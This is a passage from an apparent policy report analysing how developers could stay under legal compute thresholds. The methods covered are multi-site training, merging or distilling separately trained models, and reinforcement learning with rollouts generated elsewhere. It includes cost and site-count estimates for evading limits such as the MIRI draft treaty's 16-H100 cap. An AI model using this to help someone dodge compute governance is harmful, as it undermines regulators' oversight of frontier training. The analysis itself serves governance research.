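| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as models get larger. To turn it into effective compute, one needs to know how quickly loss falls with compute. In this study, loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.048. An extra loss of 1.1 percent therefore leaves

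1.011^(−1/0.048) ≈ 0.80

of the compute, so eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model wasted about a fifth. Four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model wasted about 6 percent.

This comparison makes splitting look slightly more efficient than it is. Charles and colleagues found that the outer optimizer also improves a single copy, even with no other copies to exchange updates with. Four copies of the largest model wasted nearly 10 percent of their compute compared with that stronger single-site run. If the same held for the three sites in the running example, they would need about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^25. Each site would perform 8.9 × 10^24, still below the hypothetical limit of 10^25 per job. However, the example is far outside the tested range, since the 10-billion-parameter runs took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the compute in the example.

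Training at many sites takes much more compute. Epoch AI infers from the same study that eight sites need about 1.5 times the compute of one site for equal performance. If every further eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute by another 1.5, then 10,000 sites need about 6 times the compute of one. Under a limit of 10^22 FLOP per site, the developer in the running example would then need about 16,000 sites instead of 2,400, and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly seven times the original amount. Training in stages under the same limit would take almost no extra compute.

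Epoch AI's extrapolation is crude, and it may be too pessimistic for a large model trained at a few dozen sites. The formula behind it assumes that the percentage penalty for adding copies is the same at every model size, but the measured penalties shrink as models grow. On the other hand, the experiments behind the formula stopped at eight copies, so they did not test the penalty at a few dozen.

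### Linking large campuses

A company that connects its own data centers has fast private links, uniform hardware and staff at every site. It usually splits a run because electricity is short, and this problem is likely to become more pressing. Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Google DeepMind had already trained the first Gemini model across several data centers, and Microsoft had signed contracts worth over $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its own data centers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, noted in 2024 that Google could also link its campuses in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train a single model.

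Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. It predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts before resorting to this.

Splitting a run among campuses of this size does little to avoid existing limits, because each one is so fast. Epoch AI puts the training speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At that speed, one site passes the European limit of 10^25 FLOP in about nine hours and California's 10^26 in less than four days. Inspectors would not overlook such campuses, but the run's total compute could still be in doubt if the campuses belonged to different companies or were in different countries.

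### Small sites on the internet

Open projects that pool computers over ordinary internet connections are a better guide to what an evader with many small sites could do. Their members have slow links and mixed hardware, come and go, and may not trust each other. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run so far and compares its result with earlier internet runs and with models trained on ordinary clusters. In the table, compute is the 6ND estimate and the score is the average over the paper's seven tests.

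| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | in a cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 61.3 |
| Consilience | over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6 |
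| K2 | in a cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | in a cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3 |

In each round of the Covenant run, every participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model seven times smaller, was about 82 percent. The improvement came mostly from compression. Participants sent only the largest changes, rounded to 2 bits each, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. They added what they had left out to their next update.

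Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain. A validator checked whether each update improved the model, which kept out faulty and copied work. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with slightly less compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* treats its results as confirmation that dispersed training works at this size. The results do confirm that the method runs efficiently and produces a decent model, but they give little evidence of how much worse the model is for having been trained across sites. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, the models were trained on different text, and nobody trained the same model in a single cluster for comparison. Lidin and colleagues suspect that data and training recipes explain most of the differences. Consilience,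 whose developers used a different compression method, scored poorly, which also shows that using plenty of compute over the internet does not guarantee a good model.

The run's total of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP is about a twentieth of the European limit and half the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a run. It is 48 times the level at which the treaty would require advance approval and monitoring. Divided among at least 70 participants, the total averages less than 7 × 10^21 FLOP each, which is below the approval level. But each participant was supposed to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s by rated speed, which would have put them just over the treaty's hardware limit of 16 H100s.

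Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough hardware this decade. One precedent it cites is Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, which reached a speed that would allow a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The other is Bitcoin. An AI network with a similar investment, roughly $30 billion, could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Based on these precedents, today's networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

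### What it would cost to pass the limits with small sites

Epoch AI's doubts concern open networks that have to recruit their members. For a company or state that buys its own hardware, the question is cost. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI tried to estimate that cost with a simulator. Rahman assumed that every site stays within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites have ordinary internet connections, and that the run may last about two years.

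| Target | Hardware cost | Operations performed (FLOP) | After losses from splitting | Centralized run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The simulator multiplies the operations performed by an efficiency, which is 0.80, 0.37 and 0.39 in the three cases, so dividing the result by the efficiency gives the operations actually performed. Drift between copies from one exchange to the next lowers the efficiency by 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the updates lowers it by about 1 percent. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different text, because the average of several good updates can be worse than any of them. This factor ranges from 0.90 for a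 few copies down to 0.15. If a model is too large for one site, several sites must each hold part of it and pass compressed intermediate results to each other, which introduces errors that lower the efficiency further.

The last column applies a separate adjustment for the limited memory of small sites, which restricts the size of the model. By the accounting in *Streaming DiLoCo*, the weights and optimizer state of a 200-billion-parameter model take up 2.4 terabytes at full precision, while sixteen H100 chips have a total of about 1.3 terabytes. The developer therefore has to train a smaller model on far more text than is efficient, which in the most expensive case is 51 times the ideal amount for the model's size. Rahman concedes that this adjustment is too harsh when the excess is moderate, because developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

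A developer that spends $3.8 billion this way thus gets a model about as good as one from a centralized run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer has passed California's limit without getting the capability that normally comes with that much compute. Extra spending also has diminishing returns, since the cost rises about 124-fold between the second and third cases while the quality-adjusted compute rises only about threefold.

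The limits in the laws, however, refer to operations, and an accurate count includes the wasted ones. In the second case the developer performs 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP and so crosses 10^25 after little more than a third of the run. The $31 million figure is therefore too high as the cost of exceeding the limit, and far too low as the cost of matching the capability of a centralized run of 10^25 FLOP. In Rahman's other results, $91 million of hardware gives the equivalent of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP and $441 million the equivalent of 1.2 × 10^25, so matching that capability costs between those two amounts. If a regulator counted effective compute instead of operations, a developer who trained inefficiently could perform more operations before reaching the limit.

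The figures also assume that something like MIRI's treaty is in force. Today no law requires developers to keep sites below 16 H100-equivalents, so a developer evading the European limit could use fewer, larger sites and lose less. A two-year run would also make little sense. Rahman calculates that, at the present pace of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months falls behind a later one that uses newer chips and methods. According to the paper, even six-month runs would exceed the limits by wide margins, but in six months the hardware in the table would perform only about a quarter of its two-year total of operations, which is below the limit in all three cases. A developer who wanted to finish that quickly would have to buy several times as much hardware.

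The developer may also run out of text. The model in the most expensive case has 180 billion parameters and, by the 6ND estimate, would need about 235 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times as many as in the running example. Rahman refers to tens of trillions of tokens and assumes the developer has enough fresh text, but acknowledges that this assumption is generous. Repeating text would make the model worse than the table suggests.

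The greatest weakness is that Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many copies. More cautious assumptions about passing intermediate results between sites would cut the quality-adjusted compute by 49 percent in one case with 2,000 sites. The estimates could also be too low, since the methods keep improving and Covenant-72B compressed its updates about nine times more than the simulator originally assumed. Rahman regards the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain but the general finding as robust, and concludes that limits on training need to be backed by chip tracking and the registration of small clusters. The finding that such a developer could pass the limits does seem robust, because passing a limit only takes enough chips and time,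 but the quality of the resulting model is much harder to predict.

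## Combining separately trained models

A developer can avoid exchanging updates between sites by training several models separately and joining them afterward. The three main ways to join them are averaging their weights, assembling parts of them into a larger model, and training one model to imitate the others. Seferis and Fist describe training experts separately and then joining them through fine-tuning as a possible form of compute structuring, but note that nobody knows how well this would work for frontier models.

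Most developers who combine models do so for reasons other than evading the rules. Training on one skill often makes a model worse at another, and separate teams can work on separate copies without waiting for each other. These developers' experiments are still the best available evidence of what an evader would gain.

### Averaging weights

Weight merging usually starts from a single checkpoint, the base. The developer makes several copies, trains each one further on different data, and adds their changes back to the base:

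θ_merged = θ_0 + Σ α_i · (θ_i − θ_0)

Here θ_0 stands for the base's weights, θ_i for the weights of copy i, and α_i for the share of that copy's changes that the developer keeps. With k copies and every α_i equal to 1/k, the result is the plain average. Variants called TIES and DARE first drop some of the changes, which can reduce conflicts between copies. Merging requires no joint training and very little computation. Averaging four models with 200 billion parameters takes about 10^12 operations, roughly as many as training one of them on a single token.

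Models that are to be averaged need the same architecture and normally a common starting checkpoint, because a single weight has no meaning outside its own network. Two models that started from different random numbers can learn the same skill but store it in different places, in which case averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. *KALAVAI* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Pari, who found that such models represent the same input differently, so their contributions interfere when averaged. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), merging works well while the models stay within a shared "basin", a region of weight settings with low error, but the gains are less reliable for large language models.

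Copies of one base model can also drift too far apart to combine well. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with an average score of 31.3 across seven kinds of tasks. They trained copies on different skills using only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and averaging these copies produced a model that scored 36.9. When some of the copies had first gone through continued pretraining on large specialized datasets, the averaged model scored 6.5 and could do almost no mathematics or programming. This is a serious problem for compute structuring, where each copy has to undergo a large amount of training.

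An averaged model can also be worse than the best model that went into it. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialists built from a 30-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. The merged model scored 67.6 across 19 benchmarks, compared with 58.1 for the base model and 68.4 for the strongest specialist.

More careful methods use data to choose the merged weights. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has each specialist model answer a few hundred problems, then uses an exact calculation to fit each layer of the combined model to what the specialists computed. When the method combined mathematics and programming specialists built from Olmo 3 7B, an open model, the result was more accurate on average than either specialist.

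### Returns from merging more models

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what each additional model contributes. They trained nine specialists from each of several base models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and tested 10,866 merged combinations. One formula fitted the average loss closely:

L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

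N is the number of parameters in the base and k is the number of merged specialists. L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as k grows, A sets how much adding specialists can help, and b is a small correction. Merging five of the nine specialists gave about 85 percent of the total improvement, and merging six gave 90 percent. Benchmark scores leveled off sooner, after about three specialists. The choice of merging method mattered little once there were about eight.

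This pattern arises because each specialist's changes have a part shared by all the specialists and a random part of their own. Averaging k sets of changes keeps the shared part at its original size and shrinks the random part, whose contribution to the loss falls roughly as 1/k. The floor is therefore the loss after one average-sized step from the base model. An evader who merges a hundred copies gets closer to that floor, but doesn't get a hundred copies' worth of learning.

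The study provides little other evidence about compute structuring. Each specialist trained on only about 20,000 to 82,000 examples, and the researchers varied the number of specialists without holding total compute fixed. They report that merging comes close to training one model on all the tasks while using negligible computing time, but that can only be true if the compute used to train the specialists is left out. They also conclude that larger models are easier to merge, because loss fell from 0.739 with a base model of 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 with one of 32 billion. Larger models have a lower loss anyway, so much of that fall probably has nothing to do with merging.

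### Assembling experts into one model

A developer can avoid averaging most of the weights by keeping several versions of them side by side. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, built a mixture-of-experts model this way:

1. They copied Llama-2 7B, a general language model, three times.
2. They trained the copies separately, on 201 billion tokens of mathematical text, 210 billion tokens of code and 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
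3. They placed the copies' feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold about two-thirds of the weights, next to each other as experts. The original model served as a fourth expert.
4. They averaged the remaining weights, including the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.
5. They added a small router that picks two experts for each token in every layer, and trained the whole model on 80 billion tokens from all the sources.

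The joint stage took 23 percent of the additional compute. The FLOP figures in the table are 6ND estimates of the training that followed Llama-2 7B, where N is the number of parameters active for each token.

| Model | Added tokens | Added FLOP | Math | Code | Knowledge | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 40.7 |
| One dense model, same data | 533 billion | 2.1 × 10^22 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 44.5 |
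| Mixture of experts, trained jointly throughout | 252 billion | 1.7 × 10^22 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 62.9 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 533 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 47.9 |

The assembled model clearly beat a dense model trained on the same data, but it also used 11.1 billion parameters per token instead of 6.7 billion. The jointly trained mixture of experts is a fairer comparison. Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave it slightly more chip time, and it came within 0.6 points of the assembled model. However, separate training uses chips more efficiently, so the assembled model was trained with about 40 percent more operations in slightly less chip time. The method saves time and money, but the experiment does not show that it produces more capability per operation, the unit used in compute thresholds.

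Scores on everyday common-sense reasoning questions hardly changed in any of these models. Llama-2 13B, a larger model whose whole pretraining took about twice the compute, scored 66.1 on the same questions. The assembled model was better at mathematics and programming, but no better at common-sense reasoning, in which none of its experts had specialized. Joint training on the same kinds of text did not improve reasoning either, so the choice of data may explain this result just as well as the splitting does.

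Later work reduced the joint stage. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) found in *FlexOlmo* that experts trained in complete isolation diverge too much to combine easily. They instead trained each expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, so that all the experts learned to work with that model. They also trained a separate piece of the router with each expert. Data owners can then combine their experts without further training, and the researchers report that the result beat a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same FLOP. The owners have to use the same public model and share their finished experts, but they don't have to share their text.

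Morrison and colleagues adapted this approach to the later stages of training. Keeping the shared layers frozen no longer worked, so they unfroze more of those layers at each stage and averaged the resulting versions. They then trained only the router, on 5 percent of the fine-tuning data.

| Skill | Initial model | Relevant expert alone | Combined model | Retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
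| Math | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | – | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Chat | 48.9 | – | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| All seven categories | 31.3 | – | 49.1 | 50.5 |

The combined model kept each expert's skill to within a point, so very little was lost in joining them. It scored almost ten points below the retrained model in programming, but the programming expert had already fallen short before the experts were joined. A better router could not have closed that gap. The combined model also has five sets of feed-forward layers where the retrained model has one, and the researchers did not match total compute, so the close overall scores don't establish equal efficiency.

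### Distilling specialists into one student

Several developers now use a version of distillation called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from several specialist teachers. They first train a specialist for each field, usually with reinforcement learning. The student then writes its own answer to a problem, and the specialist for that field computes how probable it considers each possible next token at every point in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the quantity to minimize:

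L(θ) = Σ w_i · D(π_θ ‖ π_i)

Here π_θ stands for the student's probabilities, π_i for those of specialist i, and w_i for the importance of that specialist. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

The student and its teachers normally need the same token vocabulary, but they can start from different checkpoints and differ in size. Distillation therefore avoids the main restriction on averaging, but the student has to train after the specialists have finished, with access to them or their outputs. This training can be short. Chang and colleagues raised their merged model's average score from 67.6 to 69.8 in 50 updates, two-thirds of the way to the 70.9 they would get by using the best specialist in each field. Starting from the strongest single specialist worked about as well, reaching 69.7, so merging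 first wasn't essential.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on data from all the fields together. It scored 65.9 before distillation and 69.0 after. These scores understate what joint training can do, because the model had no reinforcement learning of its own. The experiment also did not fully separate the fields, since two of the five specialists had started from checkpoints fine-tuned on several fields.

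Recent technical reports describe the method at much larger scale. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve for a model with 250 billion parameters, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples. The number of teachers hardly affects the compute required, because each problem goes to only one teacher.

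The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares a 309-billion-parameter student model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with the best teacher on each test. The student scored 94.1 against the teacher's 93.9 on a mathematics competition, and 73.4 against 74.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. It fell further behind on BrowseComp, which tests difficult web searches, with 45.4 against 51.7, and on creative writing, with 86.2 against 90.1. Xiaomi's claim that distillation preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field is therefore too strong, although it holds for most of the tests. The comparison also measures only how much of the teachers' performance the student keeps, not how well a single model would have done with all the compute used to train the specialists.

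Distillation can also erase skills that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* describes how Nvidia guarded against this for Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for those skills.

Distillation also makes compute harder to count, because the teachers' weights never enter the student. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a developer could use a teacher below the compute threshold to make a student that is at least as good and also stays below it. They recommend that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model this way. The European Union treats merged and distilled models differently.

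### Harder problems and combined skills

A model can match several specialists on familiar tests and still do worse on harder problems. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and distilled them into fresh copies of it. Copies taught by one specialist kept 97 percent of that specialist's score on school-level and moderately hard problems. On harder competition problems, they scored 11 percent lower than the original Qwen3-8B.

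Splitting the training did not cause the students' loss on the competition problems. Students that learned from several specialists scored 11.2 points below the original model, while models trained jointly by reinforcement learning on the same mixtures scored 15.7 points below it. The specialists had lost even more than the students, apparently because they had trained on narrow sets of questions. A larger teacher together with 10 percent broader data eliminated the loss.

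The researchers also tested tasks that need two skills at once. One student learned programming from one teacher and the handling of long documents from another, and improved at both. But its score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44 percent, while its teachers scored 50 and 58 percent. Across three such pairs of skills, the students scored an average of 24 percent lower than the best teacher. Joint reinforcement learning left a similar gap of 26 percent. The teachers were external models, larger and stronger than the students, so the difference in size may explain part of the gap.

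Joint training did have an advantage in a small arithmetic experiment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues taught tiny models two operations separately, then tested them on sequences that combined both. Distilled students stalled at 80 to 90 percent accuracy, and a jointly trained model eventually overtook them. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can surpass imperfect teachers because answers are checked directly. It is unclear whether this matters for large models, but the hardest tasks often require several skills together, and on such tasks a developer has the least reason to expect a combined model to match one trained in a single run.

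### A shared base and four branches

Suppose the developer in the running example spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a shared base, then trains four branches from it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each:

8 × 10^24 + 4 × (4 × 10^24) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The base is the same job as the first of the three stages in the staged plan. Each of the four branches then trains on another 3.3 trillion tokens, so the total is again 20 trillion. The developer can divide the 7,000 H100 chips among four sites and train all the branches in 67 days, with no communication between sites. All five jobs stay below the hypothetical limit of 10^25 FLOP.

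For expert assembly, the table assumes that the joint stage takes the same share of the added compute as in Branch-Train-MiX and that the model's proportions resemble those of Llama-2 7B. For distillation, it assumes that the student generates 100 billion tokens, and it includes the compute for generating, scoring and training.

| Method | Extra FLOP to combine the branches | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
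| Averaging | about 10^12 | 200 billion parameters |
| Expert assembly | 4.8 × 10^24 | 590 billion parameters, 330 billion used per token |
| Distillation | 2 × 10^23 | 200 billion parameters |

The extra work also stays below the limit in every case. Each branch and its base together total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a rule that follows a single line of descent would cover these branches. It would not cover branches of less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, however many the developer trained, unless it also added the branches together. It might not cover the distilled model either. If the student starts from the base, its own history contains only about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, because two-thirds of the computing went into the teachers.

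The quality of the result is much less certain. If the combined model is only as good on each task as the best branch, it matches a single run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and e, the share of compute that remains effective after splitting, is 0.5. If the branches lose nothing by training apart, e is 1. The value of e probably depends on the task. When each branch specializes in one field, the combined model is trained on as much text from that field as a single run on the same data, but it misses some of the benefit that training on one field brings to another. In the experiment by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, training on mathematics alone raised the score on a programming test from 12.8 to 25.0. If all four branches instead train on the same general mixture, they learn much the same things, and averaging them mainly removes noise.

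No published experiment shows where in this range a frontier model would fall. Branch-Train-MiX used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total, including the training of the original Llama-2 7B, which is less than a two-hundredth of the compute in the example. Its largest branch added about a tenth of the base model's compute, while each branch in the example adds half. Plain averaging looks especially risky with branches that long, because it failed badly after continued pretraining in tests by Morrison and colleagues. Expert assembly and distillation tolerate more divergence, and results so far suggest that they can combine most of the specialists' knowledge in one model.

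## Reinforcement learning with rollouts generated elsewhere

Developers usually train specialists like those in the previous section with reinforcement learning. The machines that generate the rollouts (the model's attempts at tasks) can be in a different country from the machines that update the weights, or belong to a different company. A rule that counts only the computation used for updates can miss more than half of the total.

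### The training loop

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a run in which volunteers around the world generated rollouts for a central training cluster. The AI company Prime Intellect organized it and started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each round had five steps:

1. The central cluster sent its current weights to the generating machines.
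2. The machines drew problems in mathematics and programming, and the model wrote 16 answers to each.
3. A program scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a small penalty for missing a requested length.
4. Validators checked that the answers came from the right model. The cluster dropped problems whose answers taught it nothing, and the machines kept generating until 256 useful problems were available.
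5. The cluster updated the weights, and the next round began.

The update depends on how each answer compares with the other answers to the same problem:

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and A_i is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore normally discard some rollouts, and they discard more when the problems are very hard or very easy for the model.

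### Why distance matters less than in pretraining

Unlike sites that pretrain one model together, machines that generate rollouts have no weight changes to combine, so they never need to contact each other, and a slow one does not hold up the rest. They also send back very little data. In INTELLECT-2, a round of 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each would be roughly 160 megabytes of text, while the weights sent to the machines took up 62 gigabytes.

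Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, measured how much of this outgoing traffic is necessary. Sending all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 128 seconds, while generating a batch of rollouts takes about 45. But only 1 to 3 percent of the weights differ from one update to the next, because each update changes them very slightly and most of the changes disappear when the trainer rounds the weights to 16 bits for the generating machines. Sending only the changed weights made each transfer 79 times smaller. With models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and machines in up to four regions, training ran at most 9 percent slower than in an ideal single data center.

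Generation also needs less memory, because the machines hold the weights but not the optimizer's state. Sixteen H100 chips have too little memory to train the 200-billion-parameter model in the running example, but they can easily hold its weights. A developer limited to small sites could therefore generate rollouts there with the full model.

### What stale weights cost

While new weights are on their way, the generating machines keep working with old ones. The resulting rollouts are "off-policy": an older version of the model wrote them, and the current version might have answered differently. Their scores are still correct, so they remain useful, but the trainer has to allow for the difference. It usually does so with a ratio for each token:

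ρ = (probability under the current weights) / (probability when generated)

If the two versions have drifted far apart, the ratios become extreme and the updates erratic.

Short delays seem to do no harm. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rollouts up to four updates old, and its scores rose as quickly as with no delay. In the full run, the rollouts were at least two updates old. *INTELLECT-3*, a report on Prime Intellect's next model by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), describes stricter precautions. The trainer ignored tokens with ratios below 0.5 or above 5, and discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the model. In early tests with a delay of eight updates, training collapsed with one common algorithm. Even with identical weights, the generating and training software can produce noticeably different probabilities, a mismatch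 that the researchers say can crash a run after several days.

Much older rollouts need a different approach. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (*Reuse your FLOPs*, 2026) found that training directly on old solutions to hard problems was unstable or reduced the variety of the model's answers. They instead gave the model the beginning of an old solution and trained it only on its own continuation. This method reached the same training score as the best alternative with half the compute, even after counting the compute used to find the old solutions. The old solutions could also come from a different model family. A developer can therefore use rollouts that it generated months earlier for another purpose, so a counting rule has to specify whether the compute spent generating them counts toward the new model's total.

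The share of compute that remains effective after this kind of splitting, e in the earlier formula, is probably close to 1 when delays are short. *ECHO-2* (2026) also reports that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did as well with widely dispersed generation as with centralized training. These comparisons used models far smaller than the one in the running example.

### Documented runs

INTELLECT-2 showed that the loop works with strangers' machines, though the model improved little. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, while it became slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the limited improvement to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had. Sending out the weights took 14 minutes on average, but this overlapped with other work, so the training chips were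 rarely idle. Generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training, or about four-fifths of the total.

The largest documented case is Composer 2, Cursor's coding model built on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Cursor used AI chips in three regions, and an outside company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every update, Cursor uploaded the changes to the weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them. A full copy of the weights at 16 bits would be about 2 terabytes, but the changes came to only a few gigabytes. The generating clusters needed no direct connection to the training cluster, and training continued through partial and complete outages of the generation service.

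Idle chips that normally serve customers give companies with several data centers a simpler reason to generate rollouts at a distance. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system for using such chips in a second data center. One copy of the model waits 2.5 seconds for new weights to arrive over the link between the sites, and the other copies then get them locally in under half a second.

Many developers run generation and training on separate servers that are close together. INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token, was trained with reinforcement learning in a single cluster. Of the 60 servers, 44 generated rollouts and 16 updated the weights, so generation used 73 percent of the chips.

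### Counting the operations

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it about 6N, where N is the number of parameters used per token. If the model generates G tokens and the developer keeps K of them for training, the total is

C = 2N·G + 6N·K

Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens and the developer keeps a quarter of them:

- Generation: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
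- Updates: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting only the updates leaves out 57 percent of it. In general, if the developer keeps a share k of the tokens, generation makes up 1/(1 + 3k) of the total. That is 25 percent if the developer keeps all the tokens and 77 percent if it keeps a tenth of them. If Jaghouar and colleagues counted this way, their ratio of 4.5 means that the machines generated about 13 tokens for every one used in training.

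The formula leaves out some computation. Many systems recalculate each kept token's probability before the update, which adds 2N per token, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the example. Long rollouts also take more compute per token, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. *RSIMed* (2026), a paper on training medical models, puts the extra compute at under 2 percent for its own short rollouts, 10 percent at 33,000 tokens and 29 percent at 124,000. Agents that work on a task for hours produce the longer kind of rollout.

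### Chip-hours

Generation takes up a larger share of the chips than of the operations. A chip generating text must read the model's weights from memory for every new token, because each token depends on the ones before it. During an update, the chip can process thousands of tokens together. Chips generating text therefore spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

Suppose H100 chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed during updates and at 10 percent during generation. To finish the example run in 100 days, the developer needs about 440 chips for updates and 2,300 for generation. Generation takes up 84 percent of the chip-hours but only 57 percent of the FLOP. A regulator who multiplied all the chip-hours by the update speed would get about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the true figure.

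The 2,300 generating chips would fit into about 150 sites of 16 chips each, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would allow outside registered facilities. The 440 training chips would still need a single site far above that limit, because updating the model works less well over long distances than generating rollouts does. That site would be conspicuous to inspectors, but less than half of the total computing would happen there.

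### How developers report rollouts

This question has only recently become important. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that fine-tuning, in which they included reinforcement learning, took so little compute that counting it would hardly change a model's total. They knew of one exception, a small robotics model. Since then, Cursor's Composer 2.5 has used most of its compute after the original checkpoint.

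The narrowest way to report the compute used in reinforcement learning is to apply the 6ND formula to the training tokens, which counts only the updates. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also counts generation, using 8N per rollout token, with 2N for generating it and 6N for training on it. *RSIMed* also includes the compute for creating the tasks and for a judge, a model that scores the answers. But its chip-hour figures leave out the separate server that did both, so its compute and chip-hour totals cover different work.

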